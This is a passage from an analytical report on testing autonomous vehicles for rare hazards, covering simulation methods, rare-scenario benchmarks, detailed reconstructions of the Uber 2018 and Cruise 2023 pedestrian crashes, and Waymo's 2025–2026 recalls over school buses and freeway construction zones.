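Ghosh and colleagues ran the same planning programs in construction zones with replayed traffic, with traffic that reacted to the car, and with no moving traffic. The table shows the share of scenes in which each program crashed.

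| Planning program | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | No moving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 51.8% | 39.1% | 35.7% |
| Pluto (learned) | 10.5% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| PlanTF (learned) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Pluto (hybrid) | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The hybrid program crashed about a third as often when the traffic could react. Reactive traffic made almost no difference for PlanTF, probably because PlanTF barely moved along its route and so had few chances to hit anyone. The Diffusion Planner crashed in more than a third of scenes even with no moving traffic, so replay can't explain most of its crashes.

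Reactive traffic doesn't give the true rate either. Replay probably produces too many crashes, but traffic that yields too readily probably produces too few. In this experiment, reactive traffic followed lane centres and kept its distance from the car ahead, but it couldn't negotiate a merge or obey a worker directing traffic. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that simplified traffic can create an "others always yield" bias. A program may push into a gap, avoid a crash because the simulated driver gives way, and receive a good score for something that would be dangerous on a real road.

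### Waymo's fatal-crash reconstructions

In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used simulation to test whether the company's software would have avoided real fatal crashes. Their study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, covered Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was then running driverless cars. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 and replaced one of the human drivers in each with Waymo's software. For some crashes they replaced each driver in turn, making 91 simulations in total.

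In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had set off the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made four less severe and made no difference in three, mainly because another vehicle hit the car it was driving from behind.

Software that obeys traffic law avoids many fatal crashes without any special skill, because the people who set them off have often been speeding or running red lights. This makes the perfect record in the 52 simulations less surprising. The 39 responses are a harder test, and avoiding 82% of the crashes is a good result. However, Waymo was testing its own software, and a reconstruction from crash records does not include what the car's sensors would have detected.

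The conclusion is also limited because all 72 crashes were ones that human drivers had. The study could show that software avoids human mistakes, but not how often it makes its own. For instance, a driverless car that enters a closed construction zone could crash in a way that human drivers rarely do.

### Making rare events common

A simulator that reproduced ordinary driving would spend nearly all its time on uneventful miles. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects the results for their increased frequency.

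Suppose a pedestrian steps out without looking in one of every 100,000 passes of a parked van, and the software hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The true rate is then one collision per 10 million passes. If pedestrians step out as rarely in simulation as they do on the road, it would take 500 million simulated passes to produce about 50 collisions.

Engineers can instead make the pedestrian step out in half of the simulated passes. In 10,000 passes, about 5,000 pedestrians step out and the software hits about 50. Pedestrians step out 50,000 times as often as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/50,000 of a collision. The estimated rate is 50 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 10,000, or one collision in 10 million passes. This gives the same answer with 1/50,000 as many passes.

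The correction depends on knowing how often the event really happens. If pedestrians actually step out once in 20,000 passes, the estimate is five times too low. The method also can't make an event more common if the simulator never produces it. Suppose parked vans sometimes roll backwards into the road, causing one collision per 5 million passes, and nobody has put this in the simulator. The true total is then three collisions per 10 million passes, but the estimate stays at one. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't add the missing collisions.

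Real traffic is also harder to handle than a single pedestrian. If engineers double the chance of an aggressive choice at each of 100 moments, a run in which all 100 choices are aggressive must count as only 1/2^100 of a run. A few runs with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Before Liu and Feng described the curse of rarity, they and their colleagues published a solution in *Nature*, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, 2023). They trained a program to choose the few moments when another driver should do something dangerous and to leave the rest of the traffic natural. They removed uneventful moments from the training data to keep them from swamping the rare ones that mattered.

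The researchers reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks and added simulated vehicles to what its software perceived. This let them test with real brakes and steering while the simulated drivers behaved dangerously without hurting anyone. As in the van example, the method sped up testing only for crashes that the model of human driving could produce.

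### How recent driving models handle rare scenarios

Several research groups have published collections of rare scenarios since 2025. Their results show which situations are hard for current methods, but not how well Waymo's or Baidu's robotaxis would do, because the systems tested are mostly research models.

For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 scenarios over two years to build the KITScenes LongTail dataset. It includes accidents, construction, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h. The best model, Alpamayo 2, planned paths an average of 2.5 metres from the reference path, compared with 10.9 metres for the older UniAD. Models that describe their intended actions before planning a path, as Alpamayo 2 does, generally did better. But most models' average scores still fell in the range the researchers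 use for driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction.

The models' written actions also often didn't match their planned paths, with at least one mismatch in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. For example, the text could describe a closed lane and a plan to slow down and steer left, while the planned path continued straight at the same speed. When the two disagreed, the written action was usually better. This suggests that in many of these cases the models had recognised the rare situation and chosen a reasonable response but hadn't translated it into steering and speed, a problem that more examples of strange objects might not fix.

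Gu and colleagues' 230 or so scenarios mostly test interactions with people. No planning program they tested did well in the part most prone to collisions, where the highest score was 0.651 out of 1, from a hybrid of rules and learning. The Diffusion Planner made the most progress along its route but had one of the lower safety scores, 0.425. To save computing time, the researchers generated the pedestrians' movements in advance for this part, so the pedestrians couldn't respond to the car being tested. When the pedestrians were simulated live, an evaluation took 15.1 hours instead of 1.5.

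Ghosh and colleagues built the ROADWork4D collection from dashcam videos recorded only in daytime and good weather. The main difficulty for driving programs was the layout of the construction zone. When the team stopped penalising programs for using a lane that the human driver had avoided, the best score rose from 57.5 to 68.8. Training on scenes from just one city improved PlanTF's performance across all 17 cities, and training on ten gave most of the available benefit. What a program learns in one city therefore seems to carry over to others to some extent, at least between American construction zones.

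*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these collections, with 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. The clips come from logs that Motional, a driverless-car company, had already filtered. An AI model scored each stretch of driving for difficulty using only the front camera, and people confirmed about 82% of those that scored at least 5 out of 10. Training on written explanations of these scenes improved planning even when the model no longer produced explanations while driving. But the collection includes an unusual event only if it changed what the car did. Clips in which the car failed to detect a hazard and drove past it might therefore have been left out, although they could be the most useful.

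A failure rate on any of these sets can't be converted into failures per mile, because the researchers chose the scenarios for difficulty and variety. Gu and colleagues placed each type of situation in three to five locations, regardless of how often it happens on real roads. Researchers also define failure differently from one set to another. Sun and colleagues took 151 scenes from Waymo's long-tail collection and checked planned paths for threats that an expert driver's path didn't pose. They found such threats in 65% of the paths from a leading planner called Poutine and 51% of those from another called RAP. These figures are much higher than a crash rate because they include possible future risks and poor-quality driving. The researchers also removed scenes where it was obviously uncertain what would happen next, which may be where caution matters most.

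### How much of the gap simulation can close

The case for simulation is strong when a company already knows about a rare event. Suppose the event happens once in 10 million miles, and engineers have written a fix. They can test the fix on 3,000 simulated versions before releasing it, while meeting the event 3,000 times on the road would take about 30 billion miles. If all 3,000 runs succeed, they can be about 95% confident that the fix fails in fewer than one in 1,000 versions of the kind they simulated. They can then use log replay to check whether the fix has broken anything else. Nobody gets hurt in these tests, and the fleet doesn't have to keep driving with a known fault while it collects more examples.

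Simulation could also help with a heavy tail. In Koopman's example, the fleet facing 10,000 equally rare types of hazard needs about 6.9 billion miles of driving to halve its risk. If engineers could think of half of those types, simulate them realistically and fix the problems, they would halve the risk before the cars went into service. Engineers may therefore find more of the tail by imagining hazards than by driving, and models such as Waymo's make it much easier to test the hazards they imagine.

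But simulation alone can't show whether the list covers half of the tail or a tenth of it. Random variation can uncover new combinations of things the simulator already contains, such as a worker holding a stop sign beside a parked van in low sun, but it can't produce a new kind of vehicle or a behaviour the traffic model has never learned. So simulation can close much of the deployment gap for known rare events, some of it for unfamiliar combinations, and very little for events outside the model. Only real-world driving can reveal how large that last group is.

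Even for known events, the simulated version has to be close enough to the real one. For example, Waymo could simulate thousands of lane closures to support its return to Californian freeways. The DMV would still need evidence that cars that pass in simulation also pass on real freeways, and Waymo's current freeway tests could provide it.

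## Two crashes examined: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Crash investigators can work out what a car's software did in each fraction of a second, which can't be learned from counts of crashes or disengagements. Two investigations help explain how testing misses problems. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside seriously injured one in San Francisco. Both cars' sensors had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact.

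### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact.

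The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between unknown object and vehicle. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as an unknown object at 1.5 seconds and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. At each change it discarded its record of where she had been. It assumed that unknown objects stay still and that vehicles and bicycles travel along their lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it therefore predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, although she was walking into it.

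Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it classified the person as a pedestrian throughout, and it never classified this woman as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that a false alarm wouldn't cause a violent stop, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the crash. It calculated that braking couldn't, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

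Removing the one-second wait would probably not have saved her. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the time left. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph. The software's best chance to avoid hitting her was in the previous 4.4 seconds, when it was tracking her but predicting her path wrongly.

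The safety driver was looking down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Records from her phone's streaming account showed a television programme playing throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

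Uber had removed other safeguards. In autumn 2017 it cut the staff in each test car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

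Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the drivers for such pedestrians, but it had not prepared its software for them.

Most of the earlier encounters presumably ended safely because the software recognised an ordinary pedestrian or the safety driver took over. This time, the bicycle may have made the pedestrian harder to classify. If so, thousands of uneventful trips gave little warning because they rarely included a person crossing the road whom the software couldn't identify.

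Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second wait. When the company simulated the same scene with the new version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The simulation is good evidence that the changes fixed this sequence, but little evidence of how the software would handle other objects it might struggle to classify.

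### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis has many redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two documents and was more critical of the car's design.

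At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The table combines Exponent's timings with Koopman's. Zero is the moment when the Cruise car hit her.

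| Seconds | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane as the car speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph | The software predicts that she will be clear in time and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan conflict | The software doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first | The Cruise car, at 17.6 mph, doesn't respond |
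| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her forward | The software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it | The car speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph | It is too late to avoid her |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | The software places her at the side of the car and records a side impact |
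| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | The software doesn't recognise that she is there |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph | The software has chosen a pullover instead of an emergency stop |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop | The software detects a problem with the car's motion but not a trapped person |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | It has dragged her about 20 feet |

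### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the woman. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from the Cruise car's speed would take another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but the Cruise car hit her only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Some drivers would also not have seen the first collision because glare or a windscreen pillar blocked their view.

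Software can react much faster. Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped before hitting her if the software had ordered braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the car's lane. Koopman concludes that the car had time to avoid her completely. But if it had waited until she landed, it would have had to respond with no delay.

The collision in the next lane gave the software more time, with 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last moment when braking could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent wrote that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation, unless the software took more than two seconds to react.

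Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while the pedestrian was in its lane. Its speed more than doubled in those 2.6 seconds, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software correctly predicted that she would clear the lane, but the extra speed left less time to respond to anything unexpected. He argues that Exponent judges the car by inconsistent standards, because it accepts the acceleration towards a pedestrian, which a cautious driver would avoid, but uses human reaction times to excuse the late braking.

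### Why the car moved off again

Exponent traced the dragging to an error in the software's estimate of the woman's position. The software located an impact partly from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before this impact, she was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

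Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. Because the software classified this collision as a side impact, it instead directed the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the first mistake.

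A camera on the car's left side still recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, and the mismatch in wheel speeds eventually made the car stop. Without that, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. The software had started moving the car about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so nobody had time to look at the images or tell the car to wait.

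Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The design itself couldn't handle what had happened. Koopman calls this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency, as opposed to a defect in how engineers implemented the design.

A human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too, but would probably not have dragged her. According to Exponent, an alert and attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out more.

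### Whether this was a rare scenario

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and an edge case. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through such a sequence. Koopman quotes both remarks from Quinn Emanuel's report.

Cruise (2023) told NHTSA that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be 5% to 39%, so Cruise could have tested carefully for years without seeing one.

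The same rate would be far too high for a large fleet. In February 2026 Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week. Waymo's software is different, but a fleet of that size with Cruise's estimated rate would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

The crash also seems rarer the more detail its description includes. A Nissan throwing a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, with one of the pedestrian's legs raised towards the next lane and the lane edge mislabelled on the map, may never happen again. Cruise had described earlier crashes in much the same way. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* called the cause of a collision with a bus "exceptionally rare", although the company's cars encountered similar buses every day. In a recall filing, Cruise (2022) called another crash a "singular incident".

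It makes more sense to group events that the same fix would prevent. A car could stay stopped after a collision until its software or a remote worker had worked out where everybody was. That rule would have protected this woman, and it would also protect a cyclist who fell under the bumper or a pedestrian the car had knocked down. Neither of those cases involves a second vehicle, and engineers could have foreseen both.

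The trigger was rare, but the hazard was foreseeable. Many kinds of collision can leave a person under a car, so allowing the car to move off before locating them was a general design fault. The crash is weaker evidence for Koopman's heavy-tail argument than it first appears, because one fix could cover many triggers.

The fault is harder to excuse because the car moved off even though Cruise had designed its software to allow for the possibility that it had hit a person. After a collision, the software treated anything it had hit that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a possible person. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's trouble classifying her as a pedestrian did not contribute to the pullover.

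The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects this encouraged designs that cleared the lane quickly. He would accept a short blockage while remote staff assessed the scene.

Uber's one-second wait had the similar purpose of preventing unnecessary emergency stops. Test cars encounter false alarms and blocked lanes far more often than they hit people. Engineers who judge a design mainly by its test record will therefore see plenty of the nuisance it prevents and perhaps none of the harm it can cause in an emergency.

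### What the two explanations mean for testing

Based on Exponent's analysis, engineers could simulate impacts from many angles, with the person in different positions, and check whether the software can tell a frontal impact from a side one. They could also look for other mislabelled lane edges. These tests are necessary, but they cover only the errors behind this crash. A different error could still cause another car to start moving with somebody underneath.

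Koopman recommends a broader requirement, that a car should not move after a collision until there is no doubt about the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also warns that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

Engineers could test this requirement on a closed course by placing a dummy under a stationary car and checking that the car stays put. They could then repeat the test with an incorrect map, a blocked lidar or a lost connection to remote staff. They wouldn't need to have foreseen the Nissan's part in the crash to run these tests. A simulation would also be useful, provided it continued past the impact to include the pullover.

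Koopman's approach is the better guide for testing because it doesn't depend on predicting how the person got there. Exponent's approach is still needed to find out which parts failed and whether a repair works.

Road testing with safety drivers might not have revealed the fault that caused the dragging in San Francisco, even if a test car had been in the same crash. Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, who failed to protect the pedestrian, an attentive driver who felt the impact would probably have kept the car stopped, preventing the pullover and the dragging. The company would have learned that its car had hit somebody but might not have discovered what the software would do next.

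### The recall

On 7 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall of the collision detection subsystem in 950 driverless systems. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) estimates that all of them had the defect. NHTSA (2023) summarised the defect as software that could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash.

The remedy was a software update. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise had already installed it in test cars with safety drivers and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning it to service. According to techyes' *Cruise recall 950 driverless cars pedestrian crash injury* (2023), Cruise said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October.

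In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said the update would keep the car stationary when pulling over was not the right response. This wording suggests cars would still pull over by themselves after some collisions. The software would still have to determine when this was safe, which it got wrong in October. Koopman's requirement would have kept the car still whenever a person's position was uncertain.

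### What regulators learned, and when

More than 100 Cruise employees had information about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole crash at those meetings but didn't mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably stopped officials at some of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Cruise employees said that NHTSA received a copy within hours, but the company's first written report to the agency and its ten-day report both left out the dragging. Cruise included it in its 30-day report in November.

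In its first two reports, Cruise said that a Nissan had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, but it left out the part of the crash that most clearly resulted from its own design. NHTSA's crash data depend on what companies choose to write, so a crash like this one can be counted correctly even when the company's account of it is seriously incomplete.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere two days later. Vogt resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

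Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and its parent company, found in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm had not interviewed the officials involved. That September, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

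General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Cruise had not resumed driverless service by then, so there are no rider-only miles from which to judge whether the recall remedy worked.

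## Faults found in service in 2025 and 2026, and whether the fixes held

Waymo, unlike Cruise, kept driving after its recalls, and its record since then shows how well several fixes held.

Waymo owns its cars and updates their software over the air, often before it files a recall. In 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars whose software sometimes failed to detect chains and gates, although it had updated all of them by late December 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Federal law still required the filing. The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to when a fault began or ended, and the filing's chronology and the software versions it covers are more useful. Waymo also issued two recalls in 2024, one for 444 cars that could misjudge towed vehicles and another for more than 670 cars after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix, according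 to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions*.

### School buses and the August 2025 release

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop sign, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the sign. This is because children may be crossing in front of the bus, where other drivers can't see them.

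Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that feature began causing this fault only after Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The change came in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. A car that was stopping correctly for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Each part of the software may have passed its own tests, since the fault came from combining the feature with the new predictions.

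The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus's stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. That day, a car in Atlanta also stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its left side, near students who were getting off. That month, a local television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of the Atlanta case, which NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes.

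Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. By December Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

The August software release can't explain every case. Atlanta's school district had reported six cases since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first was in May, it happened months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo's cars probably already had another, less frequent weakness around school buses.

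### How likely testing was to reveal the fault

Scaling Waymo's quarterly mileage totals gives about 24 million rider-only miles between 25 September and 14 November. Twelve citations over that distance is one per two million miles. NHTSA's figure of roughly two million miles a week gives about 15 million miles for the same period, or one citation per 1.2 million miles.

If Waymo had tested the August release in California for two months with safety drivers, at its 2025 rate of testing there, the cars would have driven about 0.56 million miles. At one citation per two million miles, they would have averaged 0.28 events serious enough for a citation. The chance of having none, and so missing the fault, is e^(−0.28), or about 76%. With NHTSA's lower mileage, that chance is a little less than two in three.

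Citations undercount the events, as the first one shows. If the cars passed buses five times as often as they received citations, two months of testing would have produced 1.4 events on average, and the chance of none would fall to about 25%. But engineers couldn't have concluded from a single event that the new release was worse than the old one, especially if older releases had occasionally passed buses too. Waymo's engineers noticed a rising rate, which takes several events to detect.

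The estimate also treats all miles as equal, but buses pick up and drop off children during only part of a school day, so test miles at midnight or in July would not reveal this fault. Two months of testing that ended on 20 August would have fallen mostly in the summer holidays, so the real chance of missing the fault could have been much higher than three in four. Counting encounters with stopped buses would be better than counting miles. NHTSA asked Waymo for that count, car by car, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). With it, anyone could calculate how often Waymo's cars passed a stopped bus when they met one and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

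Companies can also send a new release to a few cars first, which works well for common faults. But here the whole fleet received 12 citations in about seven weeks, so a trial on 1% of the cars would have taken about 60 weeks to produce one.

Log replay looks like the better tool. Waymo's cars had presumably recorded many stops for school buses, and a replayed bus stays where it was, so engineers could easily see a car setting off too early. The recall filing doesn't include a reason why Waymo's checks missed this. The tests may have checked whether the car stopped but ended before it had to stay stopped. A test could also have counted the car's departure as a success because the car was no longer holding up a bus.

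### After the November fix

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates completed by 17 November had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, was not persuaded. Its November letter to Waymo listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the violations came after Waymo told the district about a fix.

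Those five are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because the software went out in stages over 12 days and some of the cars may not have received it yet. By 1 December, though, the district had issued Waymo its 20th citation, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*.

The best-documented case after the fix had a different cause, a remote agent's wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus had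 its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car then drove past.

Waymo's November software fix could not have prevented this violation, because the car stopped correctly and waited until the agent gave it a mistaken answer. If nobody had answered, it would presumably have stayed there. The NTSB is still investigating, and its account is preliminary. The NTSB has also linked a Waymo to an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

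Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four before the agent answered and one behind the Waymo. Peña's comparison with human drivers may therefore be true even though Waymo's cars kept passing buses. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include them.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

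NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if the violations mostly happened in the first few months after the fix. The fix clearly didn't end the violations, but NHTSA's finding doesn't show that it had no effect. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025 and over four million by February, so it covered roughly 30 to 60 million miles between mid-November and the end of February. That is more than the 15 to 24 million miles in the period of the 12 citations, so most incidents would probably have come after the fix even if the violation rate hadn't changed.

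Waymo's run without citations is impressive if police and school districts kept enforcing the law as before. There were about 20 weeks of school from the start of April to early November. At four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 80 million miles in that time. At the autumn 2025 rate, that should have brought about 40 citations, so chance can't explain why there were none. Some of the additional driving may have been in cities with fewer cameras on their buses, and a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it. Still, the most likely explanation is that Waymo made further changes in early 2026 that did more than the official remedy. In its statement, Waymo mentions "significant improvements" without identifying them.

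### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays matter much more at 70 mph. A car at that speed travels over 300 metres in ten seconds, so it could be well inside a construction zone before a remote agent answered a question about cones.

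NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records the first known cases, in which one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the city until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise a construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In a hypothetical example of the second cause, traffic is braking and merging on the left while the closed lane on the right is empty. Software that mostly compares the risk of hitting other vehicles could choose the empty lane even if it had detected the cones.

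The two causes need different repairs. Better detection would help a car that missed the zone, but not one that detected it and drove in anyway. The filing doesn't give the number of cars each cause affected.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of a freeway ride in May. He said the car sped up as lanes merged ahead of a construction zone, despite warning signs and lights, and that police chased it. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

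Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and decided on a recall of 3,871 cars on 8 June. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority over other hazards. The software also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside a construction zone, which would help even when recognition came late. Waymo combined the update with better information about planned closures and more remote assistance for cars that entered a construction zone.

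Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on 29 July, so many passengers may have waited another month for freeway rides.

### The second freeway pause

The June remedy didn't hold. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury.

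Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, dates this to 5 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits Waymo's date of 9 November for the three entries. Either one date is wrong or there were two similar episodes within days.

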